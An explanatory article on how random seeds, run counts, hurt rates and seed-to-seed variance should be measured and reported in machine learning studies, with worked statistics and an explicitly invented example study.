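# Reporting seeds, run counts and hurt rates in large machine learning studies

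## What are seeds, runs and hurt rates?

In machine learning, a seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The generator's output looks random, but the same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence. Training a neural network uses these numbers at many points, and two trainings that differ only in the seed usually produce different models and test scores. Researchers testing a new training method therefore train each network several times. Large studies do this for many networks and datasets, with hundreds or thousands of trainings in all. Some summarize the results as a hurt rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the new method did worse than the baseline, the ordinary method it is compared with.

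In a small invented study, a team tests a new regulariser, an addition to training that discourages a network from memorising its examples. The networks sort photographs into 100 classes and are scored on their accuracy on 10,000 test images not used in training. The team tries three architectures, or network designs: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which belong to one family and differ mainly in depth, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer with a different kind of design. It trains each architecture with seeds 1 to 5, with and without the regulariser for each seed. A run is one model trained and evaluated once, with one seed, so the study has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 runs.

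### What the seed fixes

A network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training goes through the examples in small batches and changes the weights after each batch. The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the data, the random cropping or flipping of training images (data augmentation), and the random choice of which parts of the network to switch off at each step (dropout). Some models need other random numbers too. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) studies image generators that add fresh noise at every training step and start from new noise each time they produce an image, so it uses separate seeds for training and for producing images (sampling).

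"The seed" of a run is often several numbers. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) wrote a training program with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. *Reproducibility* (2026), a manual page for the widely used training library PyTorch, lists three random number generators that a user may have to seed separately: PyTorch's own, Python's, and the one in the numerical package NumPy. It is easy to miss one. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the weights and dropout but never reached the code that shuffles the data, so the runs for all three seeds in each group went through the training examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and notes that its error bars cover only part of the seed variation.

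Varying only one source of randomness may miss little of the spread. Jordan varied one source while holding the other two fixed, with 4,000 runs per setting. After 64 passes through the data, varying the initial weights alone gave a spread of 0.158 accuracy points, against 0.160 for varying all three. Summers and Dinneen (2021) had already explained why in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. Training is so unstable that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows produces about as much spread as a new set of initial weights. But in Jordan's shorter trainings a single source gave less than the full spread, and in the image generators of Dufour and colleagues the initial weights alone gave 67% of it and data order alone 51%.

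### What the seed leaves open

Computers round nearly every result, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can change from one run to the next.

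*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect and two others that a fixed seed does not remove. Parallel processes that prepare the data may finish in an unpredictable order, which reshuffles the data. Libraries also "autotune" by timing several algorithms for the same operation and keeping the fastest, which can differ from run to run. The low-level operations have no seed, so a user can only switch them to a deterministic mode, which reduced speed by about 15% in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

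Changing the machine or software version brings further differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed, and that conventional data loaders change the batch order when the number of parallel workers changes. PyTorch's developers do not promise identical results across releases or platforms. Exact repetition is still possible. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model so that anyone can recompute any single step, bit for bit, on different hardware, though this reduced speed.

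Pham and colleagues trained one image classifier, WideResNet-28-10, sixteen times with the same seeds, libraries and type of GPU, and its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. This 2.9-point gap between the best and worst runs was the widest they found, but the typical spread was also nearly as large as when the seeds varied. For the tiny network LeNet1, the same-seed gap was 0.1 point. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% did not know of such variation or were unsure about it.

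Newer measurements are mostly smaller. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) reports variation of up to 0.3 points between runs with the same seed. Dufour and colleagues retrained an image generator 24 times with one seed. The weights differed by 5–6% of their overall size, but the spread in FID, a standard image-quality score, was 0.047, compared with 0.44 across seeds. Hardware noise can be nearly as large as the seed's effect or negligible in comparison, so the 2020 figure is not a reliable guide to other setups. A few reruns with an unchanged seed will show how large the noise is in a particular setup.

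The same caution applies to evaluation. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave six text-to-image models the same prompt and seed, once alone and once in a batch with other prompts. Most models produced a different image in the batch. Exact repeats of either setup gave bit-identical images, so the difference came from batching rather than chance. Researchers who score a baseline and a new method at different batch sizes, or on different GPUs, can mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the method.

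### Test items, runs, cells and groups

A study's results are grouped into runs, runs into cells, and cells into experiment groups. In the invented study, each run has 10,000 graded test images. Runs in the same cell share an architecture, task and training recipe, and differ only in their seed. The study has six cells of five runs, because each of its three architectures appears with and without the regulariser. An experiment group is a set of cells that the team ran for one purpose or under shared conditions. If the team later tries four more strengths of the regulariser on ResNet-18 alone, with five seeds each, this second group adds 20 runs, and ResNet-18 then accounts for 30 of the study's 50 runs.

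Authors use other words for these levels. Jordan's term "training configuration", which covers everything except the seed, corresponds to a cell. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) call a run a "seed replicate" and the set of runs in a cell a "dataset replicate". Their 186 experiments of 100 runs each make 18,600 runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a run is one pass of a language model, with its surrounding software, through a set of problems, and involves no training.

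A single paper can also contain several correct counts, only one of which is the number of training runs. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), on learning from images of human brain tissue, lists 93 training runs by experiment. Its main analysis leaves out four of them, which used other test subjects, and adds seven models saved halfway through longer runs. That gives 96 configurations and, with three test subjects each, 288 scores.

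The choice of level determines how much evidence there is. The 30 runs of the invented study's first group yield 300,000 graded images, but treating these as 300,000 independent observations would be pseudoreplication, a mistake Krishnamachari (2026) describes in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students. For example, a simulation that sends a million data packets in one run has one experimental unit, observed a million times. Analysts can avoid this mistake by choosing the unit of analysis (what counts as one independent observation) before computing anything. The tutorial's safe default is to reduce each run to one number, but the right unit depends on the claim. The team has five seeds for testing the claim that "the regulariser helps ResNet-18 on this task", but only three architectures, two of them close relatives, for testing the broader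 claim that "the regulariser helps image classifiers".

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The five baseline runs of ResNet-18 scored 76.1, 76.5, 75.8, 76.9 and 76.2. Their mean is 76.3.

The standard deviation measures the spread of individual runs. The deviations from the mean are −0.2, +0.2, −0.5, +0.6 and −0.1, and their squares add up to 0.70. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives 0.175, and the square root is 0.42. Someone about to train this network once can use this figure to estimate how far from the average the score is likely to land.

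The standard error describes how far the mean of these five runs may be from the mean over infinitely many seeds. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, 0.42/√5 = 0.19.

A 95% confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range of long-run averages that are compatible with the data. For five runs, the multiplier on the standard error is 2.78, from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the interval is 76.3 ± 0.52, or about 75.8 to 76.8. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true long-run average, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

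More runs shrink the standard error and the interval but leave the standard deviation about the same. With 20 runs of the same spread, the standard deviation would stay near 0.42, while the standard error would fall to 0.09 and the interval to about ± 0.20. In Dufour and colleagues' study, FID scores across 25 training seeds had a standard deviation of 0.44, but the 95% interval of the mean was only ± 0.18. Someone who trains that model once should use the standard deviation to judge how far their score might fall from the mean.

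A paper could thus print the same five ResNet-18 scores as 76.3 ± 0.42, ± 0.19 or ± 0.52, and readers can't tell which measure is meant unless the paper states it. Conventions are little help because they vary even within biomedicine. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) found that clinical articles mostly give the standard deviation and basic-science papers the standard error. The confidence level of an interval of plus or minus one standard error also depends on the sample size. It is 68% in large samples but only 58% with three observations, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*.

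The team needs the interval of the differences to judge the regulariser. Runs using the regulariser and the same five seeds scored 76.6, 76.4, 76.5, 77.3 and 76.2, an average gain of 0.30 points with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.72. The interval includes zero, so five seeds aren't enough to tell whether the regulariser helps ResNet-18.

### Hurt, win and tie

One comparison sets a run with the regulariser beside the baseline run of the same architecture and seed. If the new score is worse, the comparison is a hurt; if better, a win; if equal, a tie. These are the invented differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

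| Architecture | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 1 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 | 1 of 5 |
| ViT-S | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 4 of 5 |

Six of the 15 comparisons are hurts, eight are wins and one is a tie. The hurt rate is 6/15 = 40% and the win rate is 8/15 = 53%. Both are pooled rates, computed over all comparisons. Averaging the three architectures' hurt rates (20%, 20% and 80%) also gives 40%, but only because each architecture has five comparisons.

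The hurt rate depends on how the team defines ties and what it compares. If the team decides beforehand that differences of up to 0.2 points count as ties, two hurts become ties and the rate falls to 4/15, or 27%. If it compares cell averages instead of single runs, there are only three comparisons, one of which is a hurt, so the rate is 33%. Published studies use quite different units. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) ranks 30 search configurations by the estimated probability that the best of five runs beats a baseline on a majority of 12 pairings of model and problem.

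Counting helped and harmed cases is an older practice in search engine research, where a method that improves results on average may ruin them for some queries. *Improving Query Expansion Using WordNet* (2013) gives the share of queries that improved by more than 5% over the baseline, as a sign of a method's safety. *Deep Neural Networks for Query Expansion using Word Embeddings* (2018) uses a "robustness index", the number of improved queries minus the number of worsened ones, divided by the total number of queries. For the invented study, that index would be (8 − 6)/15 = 0.13.

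Counting is also useful in large machine learning studies because their metrics can use different scales. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and higher is better, while FID has no upper limit and lower is better, so a one-unit gain in accuracy cannot be averaged with a one-unit gain in FID. "Worse than the baseline" means the same thing on both scales. The count is also close to what practitioners want to know before adopting a method, which is whether it will harm their model. In the invented study, the average change over all 15 comparisons is a gain of 0.1 points, which would mislead anyone training a ViT-S. However, the count treats a loss of 0.1 points the same as a loss of 0.9.

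## How much do results vary from seed to seed, and does it depend on the architecture?

The five invented ResNet-18 scores had a standard deviation of 0.42 accuracy points. In published measurements this figure ranges from under 0.2 points for a well-trained image classifier to more than 10 for some text classifiers. The difference depends partly on the architecture, but also on the dataset, training length, metric and test set size.

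Reimers and Gurevych (2017) retrained two systems that find names in text, and the one with the lower published score did better across many seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) raised the issue of seed variation in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Picard (2021) found seeds whose results differed by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Jordan points out that less than one point separated the two leading methods for most of that benchmark's history.

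### One hundred seeds per cell

Coakley and Gundersen designed their 18,600 runs to compare architectures on two tasks. For image classification, they trained ResNets of six depths and vision transformers (ViTs) of three sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and two smaller datasets, Oxford Flowers and UC Merced. For forecasting, they trained four architectures to predict series such as road traffic, weather and the temperature of electrical transformers. Autoformer and iTransformer use the transformer design, TSMixer stacks simple fully connected layers, and NLinear is a linear model. Every experiment used the same 100 seeds, and all runs used one type of GPU in deterministic mode, so differences within an experiment come from the seed alone. The main results cover 122 of the 186 experiments, 28 in image classification and 94 in forecasting.

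The study describes each cell's 100 scores by their spread, symmetry and outliers. It measures spread by the standard deviation and the range, the gap between the best and worst run. It measures symmetry by skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a long tail stretches towards high values. To find outliers, Coakley and Gundersen take the middle half of the scores and count every run that lies beyond its edges by more than 1.5 times its width. In a bell curve, about 0.7% of runs lie that far out, half of them on the bad side. Like a hurt rate, this count does not depend on the metric's scale, so it can be compared across the two tasks.

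Even similar architectures can differ a lot in how much their results vary from seed to seed. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.22 points for ResNet20, 0.61 for ResNet56 and 0.17 for ResNet110. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.44, 1.41 and 0.49, so ResNet56 again varied about three times as much as the others. The gaps in forecasting are wider. On one dataset of hourly electrical transformer temperatures (ETTh1), predicted 96 steps ahead, Autoformer's average error was 0.458 with a standard deviation of 0.0141. iTransformer's average error was 0.405 with a standard deviation of 0.0009, about fifteen times smaller.

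Neither a model's parameter count nor its average score reliably predicts how much its results vary from seed to seed. Forecasting models with lower error tended to have smaller ranges, but the correlation was moderate (0.42), and the study could not establish one for image classifiers.

### Lopsided scores and bad runs

Many of the distributions do not follow a bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample is compatible with one, and 71 of the 122 distributions failed (59 of 94 in forecasting and 12 of 28 in image classification). With 100 runs the test can detect trivial deviations, so they also graded the size of each deviation and rated 39 of the 71 as substantial, 37 of them in forecasting.

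They then asked whether more than half of all distributions fail, and after correcting for multiple tests found good evidence of this only in forecasting. That is a high threshold, and 12 of the 28 image cells still failed. If every distribution were a bell curve, the test would reject only about 5% of them, or one or two cells. This is strong evidence that some image classifiers also deviate from a bell curve, though mostly by a little.

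Forecasting models averaged 2.83 unusually bad runs per 100 seeds, against 1.0 for image classifiers trained from scratch. Breaking the counts down by architecture changes the picture:

| Architecture | Cells failing the normality test | Unusually bad runs per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| NLinear | 23 of 24 | 5.6 |
| Autoformer | 20 of 24 | 3.0 |
| TSMixer | 10 of 24 | 1.4 |
| iTransformer | 6 of 22 | 1.1 |
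| ResNets | 5 of 12 | 1.4 |
| ViTs | 7 of 16 | 0.5 |

(The last column leaves out six ViT cells that started from pretrained weights.)

The difference in bad runs between forecasting and image classification looks mostly like a difference between architectures. NLinear and Autoformer account for 207 of the 266 bad forecasting runs, while TSMixer and iTransformer had about as many per 100 seeds as the ResNets. Coakley and Gundersen suggest that image classifiers are steadier because researchers have developed far more regularisation methods for them; they counted over 17 times as many publications. That may be part of the reason, but iTransformer uses only dropout and early stopping, both general-purpose methods, and it had fewer bad runs than the ResNets.

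A "mean ± standard deviation" describes lopsided scores badly. The most extreme case is NLinear on a second set of transformer temperatures (ETTh2), predicted 336 steps ahead, where the error over 100 runs was 0.4277 ± 0.0062. The best and worst runs were 0.0608 apart, almost ten standard deviations, while 100 draws from a bell curve typically span about five. The skewness was 8.4, which is possible in 100 runs only if a single bad run produced most of the variance. Without that run, the standard deviation would be less than half as large. A team that drew five of these 100 seeds at random would miss that run 95% of the time and report a much smaller "±". Even the standard deviation over all 100 runs doesn't show that the large deviations are all toward higher error.

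### Longer training can narrow or widen the spread

Image classifiers' results vary more when training is short. Coakley and Gundersen measured ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy range was 11.04 points after 10 epochs, 2.18 after 50 and 1.18 after 200, while average accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.2%. The range did not shrink steadily, rising from 1.54 points at 100 epochs to 1.81 at 125. A small ViT's range fell from 3.29 to 1.31 points, with most of the drop in the first 50 epochs.

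Jordan saw the same pattern in a different ResNet, where the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 scores fell from 0.56 points after 4 epochs to 0.15 after 64. The range after 64 epochs was still 1.4 points, because Jordan trained 60,000 networks and more runs produce more extreme scores. Ranges are comparable only between studies with similar numbers of runs.

The effect of longer training on the range across seeds varied between forecasting models. Autoformer's range on ETTh1 tripled from 0.088 after one epoch to 0.269 after ten, and its average error rose from 0.459 to 0.511. TSMixer's range was smallest after 20 of 100 epochs, iTransformer's hardly changed, and NLinear's shrank from 0.0191 to 0.0008.

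Coakley and Gundersen conclude that early stopping, which ends training once the error on separate validation data stops improving, gives both good scores and a small spread. Their main forecasting experiments used early stopping, and on ETTh1 the results for three of the four architectures support this conclusion. But NLinear's range with early stopping was 0.0269, more than thirty times its range after ten full epochs, probably because some runs stopped too soon. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, many of NLinear's bad runs come from the stopping rule and would disappear with a different training procedure.

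### Text classifiers and language models

Seeds can matter far more when researchers adapt a pretrained language model to a small dataset, a step called fine-tuning. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained nine kinds of model, with 100 seeds each, to judge the sentiment of financial news, detect fake news and answer yes/no questions. They scored the models by accuracy and F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

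Yuan and Zobel also used the bootstrap to separate the effect of the seed from that of the test data. It resamples the test items with replacement and rescores a fixed model each time. On sentiment, the bootstrap gave standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.015 in F1 for all seven models. Changing the seed had almost no effect on the four older statistical methods, but for the pretrained transformers it gave standard deviations of 0.111 (BERT), 0.179 (RoBERTa) and 0.209 (XLNet), each at least ten times that model's bootstrap figure. Across all tasks, the tables show a standard deviation above 0.075 for 8 of the 11 combinations of transformer and task (the abstract gives 9). They compare this with published claims that one of these models beats another by 0.008 to 0.017.

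Averages this unstable may mix successful training runs with failed ones. On the yes/no questions, 59% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always outputs "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.37, averaged over the two answers. The RoBERTa model in the bootstrap test scored 0.75. Across seeds, RoBERTa averaged 0.50 ± 0.15, roughly what a mixture of the two outcomes would give. Yuan and Zobel trained the transformers with common settings, without tuning each one, so better recipes might avoid many of the failures. But T5, another transformer trained the same way, had a standard deviation of only 0.020, so the architecture or its pretraining makes a difference.

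In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. For several weeks they blamed its disappointing accuracy on the training data. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds, changing nothing else, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

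The error bar usually quoted for a benchmark reflects only the choice of questions. For this benchmark it was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos say the variation from training is roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as is customary, the standard error is 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only three runs, which give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the seed standard deviation. "73.8 ± 4.4" would also describe these runs poorly, since two scored near 76, one scored near 69 and none was close to the mean.

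Some other measurements of the same three models varied little. All three reasoned in Greek throughout, and their reasoning was typically 132, 148 and 152 words long. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, with the highest share in the low-scoring run. The spread of one metric across seeds is therefore a poor guide to the spread of another.

Pretraining, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, seems to vary less from seed to seed, though researchers can rarely afford many runs. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Their internal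 statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell, but reliably forecasting the final score took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much these models agreed on multiple-choice questions and found a score of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

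The evidence from larger models is mixed. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of training text, changing the initial weights or data order can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, enough to hide the differences in many comparisons of architectures. But in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds. Each score is an average over many tasks, which reduces some of the noise. The gain from the method under test varied even less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

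Whether a given spread between seeds matters depends on the size of the effect. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways to clean web text. Its 400-million-parameter model scored near 0.15, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.004, or 2.5% of the score. Even so, all five runs on one corpus scored higher than all five on the other.

At the largest scales, even three runs may take too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. This spread measures how much a score varies near the end of training, but not how often other seeds would fail altogether.

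### How much of the spread comes from the test set?

Jordan gives the strongest argument against worrying about seeds. Two equally good networks can score differently on a particular set of test images, and Jordan found that this accounts for nearly all of the variation between seeds in standard image classification.

Suppose every trained network correctly classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 images in a test set. The other 1,000 are so ambiguous that each network has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. All the networks have the same true accuracy, 95%, but the number of ambiguous images a network gets right varies like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. Its standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8 images, or 0.16 accuracy points.

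Jordan trained 60,000 ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each and split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some seeds produced better networks, those with high scores on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Choosing the highest-scoring seed would therefore raise the published score without producing a better model.

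Jordan also measured the two parts of the variation. For each test image i, let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify it. If the errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images. Any variance beyond this must come from networks that are better or worse across many images at once. Subtracting this quantity from the observed variance, and multiplying by n/(n − 1), gives an unbiased estimate of the true variance, meaning the variance of accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images.

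For the 64-epoch training, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and the estimated true standard deviation was 0.033, so the test set accounts for about 95% of the variance. For 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the figures were 0.118 and 0.034.

Jordan's formula needs the predictions of every run on every image, but a rougher check needs only the average accuracy p and the number of test images. Independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above √(p(1 − p)/n), so anything higher points to real differences between the networks. Some of Coakley and Gundersen's image results compare with this ceiling as follows:

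| Architecture and dataset | Test images | Average accuracy | Observed standard deviation | Ceiling for test-set noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 91.2% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 92.1% | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 93.6% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| ResNet18, Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 83.5% | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| ResNet101, Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 81.0% | 1.78 | 1.23 |
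| ResNet18, UC Merced | 420 | 91.3% | 0.93 | 1.38 |

Of the 28 image cells, 24 stay below the ceiling. The other four are all ResNets: ResNet56 on both CIFAR datasets, ResNet101 on Oxford Flowers and, by a small margin, ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. For ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, the true standard deviation must be at least √(0.61² − 0.27²) = 0.55 points. ResNet18's standard deviation on UC Merced, 0.93 points, is large compared with the CIFAR-10 figures, but chance alone could produce it because the test set has only 420 images. Cells below the ceiling may still contain some real variation, because the ceiling is generous. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, it overstated the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

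Test-set noise is also unlikely to explain the worst forecasting runs. The sum of many small independent errors roughly follows a bell curve, so it would almost never produce a run like NLinear's, about nine standard deviations from the mean. Test-set noise can't explain the text classifiers' results either. XLNet's accuracy on the sentiment task had a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, but noise from its 969 test items could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points.

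In several of Jordan's experiments, seeds did produce better and worse models. After only 4 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, for example, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one was 0.52. Doubling the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) from its best value raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the true variance grew fivefold.

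When models are fine-tuned on small datasets, the real variation between seeds can be small or large. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's standard deviation was 0.80 points, of which only 0.21 remained after the correction. The larger model's was 2.24 points before the correction and 2.08 after, so almost all of its variation was real. For a model like the larger one, it makes sense to train several times and keep the run that does best on validation data.

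Performance under distribution shift, when the test data differ in kind from the training data, is another exception. Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, with a true standard deviation of 0.034 points, but on sketches of the same kinds of object the standard deviation was 0.257 points. Networks trained with different seeds can therefore look equivalent on the standard test set but perform differently on users' images that do not resemble the training data.

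Jordan did not test reinforcement learning, and the result may not carry over to it, for two reasons. A learning agent generates its own training data by acting, so a small early difference between two runs changes the data each one learns from next. Researchers can also often run as many test episodes in a simulator as they like, and as they run more, chance in the test can explain less of the spread between seeds.

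## How many runs does a comparison need, and which runs must be counted?

Five seeds were too few to tell whether the invented regulariser helps ResNet-18. The team can use a standard calculation to find how many would be enough if it knows roughly how much scores vary between seeds and chooses the smallest gain it wants to detect.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose the team trains each of two methods n times with independent seeds, and the scores of both methods have standard deviation σ. Each average then has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test with a false-positive rate of α declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds z_α/2 of these standard errors. If the true gain is δ, the observed gap scatters around δ. To pass the threshold with probability 1 − β, δ must lie a further z_β standard errors above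 it:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ².

The z values are distances from the center of the bell curve, in standard deviations. For a 5% two-sided test, z_α/2 is 1.96. β is the chance of missing a gain of size δ, and 1 − β is the test's power. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. With these customary choices, the formula reduces to n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

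Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. The seed standard deviation in Verma's runs was about 5 points, which gives:

| True gain to detect | Formula | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15.7 × (5/5)² = 15.7 | 16 |
| 3 points | 15.7 × (5/3)² = 43.6 | 44 |
| 2 points | 15.7 × (5/2)² = 98.1 | 99 |

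Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma concludes that most small gains in this field, which papers usually report from one to three seeds, rest on fewer runs than the formula requires. An image classifier whose scores vary little between runs needs far fewer. With σ = 0.2 points and a gain of one point, the formula gives less than one run per method, though the team would still need a few runs to know that σ is 0.2. The formula treats σ as known. A t-test, which estimates σ from the data, needs 17 runs in the first row instead of 16.

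Comparing the methods seed by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. The standard deviation of the differences, σ_d, then replaces √2σ, and the number of pairs is (z_α/2 + z_β)²σ_d²/δ². The ResNet-18 scores have σ = 0.42 and σ_d = 0.34, so detecting a gain of 0.3 points would take 31 runs per method without pairing and 11 with it. Pairing may not help as much with real networks, because training is so unstable that two methods that start from the same seed may soon have little in common. The team should check that σ_d is clearly below √2σ before relying on the saving.

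### Which standard deviation to use

The σ in the formula is the spread of scores across independent runs of one cell. Verma warns against replacing it with the variation between checkpoints of a single run, the variation between prompts, or the uncertainty from a finite test set.

The last of these, the test-item standard error, is the most tempting to use because anyone can compute it from a single run. If a model answers half of 500 questions correctly, its test-item standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 points. Entering 2.2 instead of 5 in the formula cuts the requirement for detecting a 2-point gain from 99 runs to 20. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.5 points and the formula gives one run, with no retraining, even though a new seed would still move the score by about 5 points.

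Jordan attributed most of the observed spread in scores between runs of well-trained image classifiers to chance in the test set. The team should still use the observed spread, without Jordan's correction, because both test-set chance and the remaining variation affect the scores it will compare.

### What goes wrong with three to five seeds

With σ = 5 and five seeds per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a t-test requires a gap of about 7.3 points. With three seeds, the required gap is 11.3 points. A five-seed study would detect a true 2-point gain less than one time in ten, and when it did, the published gain would usually be more than three times the real one.

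Small samples can also suggest a difference where none exists. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two sets of five. The averaged learning curves differed with p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so one striking split is little evidence of how often such differences occur.

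Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference where none exists. They took 42 runs of one reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference at the 5% level. With groups of five, Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances, gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the runs themselves, gave them about 10% of the time, and Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs. Judging by eye, or by whether two error bars overlap, does not control the false positive rate, as Welch's t-test roughly does even with five seeds.

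The bigger problem with using few seeds is that a comparison can miss a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm with five seeds each and found average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with p = 0.1. They calculated that a one-sided test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. When they used ten seeds per variant, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0037).

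A team that estimates σ from a small pilot can also plan too small a study. An estimate of the standard deviation from five runs is 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In one calculation by Colas and colleagues, a team with an error that large would choose 7 runs per method when it needs 17. They recommend more runs than the formula prescribes and at least 20 runs in the pilot, which few teams can afford for large models.

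A newer measurement, from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), covers more tasks. *CRAX* is a benchmark of reinforcement learning under safety constraints, and its fast simulation made it practical to run 20 seeds on all eight tasks. With two seeds, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean, averaged over eight methods and over both reward and safety cost. The half-width fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. A steep early fall is expected from Student's t distribution, whose multiplier is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five.

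Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, yet they use ten for their main results. Using ten is sensible, because an interval of ±22% separates only methods that differ a lot, and halving it would take about 13 seeds. With ten seeds, the half-width was around 5% on the two easiest tasks and 30% on the three hardest. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs agreed by chance, which a reader could not have told from the three-seed interval.

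### Pooling the noise estimate

Under the formula, a study can save compute by reducing σ or by getting more information from each run. Verma found that storing the model's weights in four bits gave a σ about a third of the 16-bit version's, so the same claim needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. Changing the setup also changes what the study tests, so this is an option only if the claim is about the lower-σ setup.

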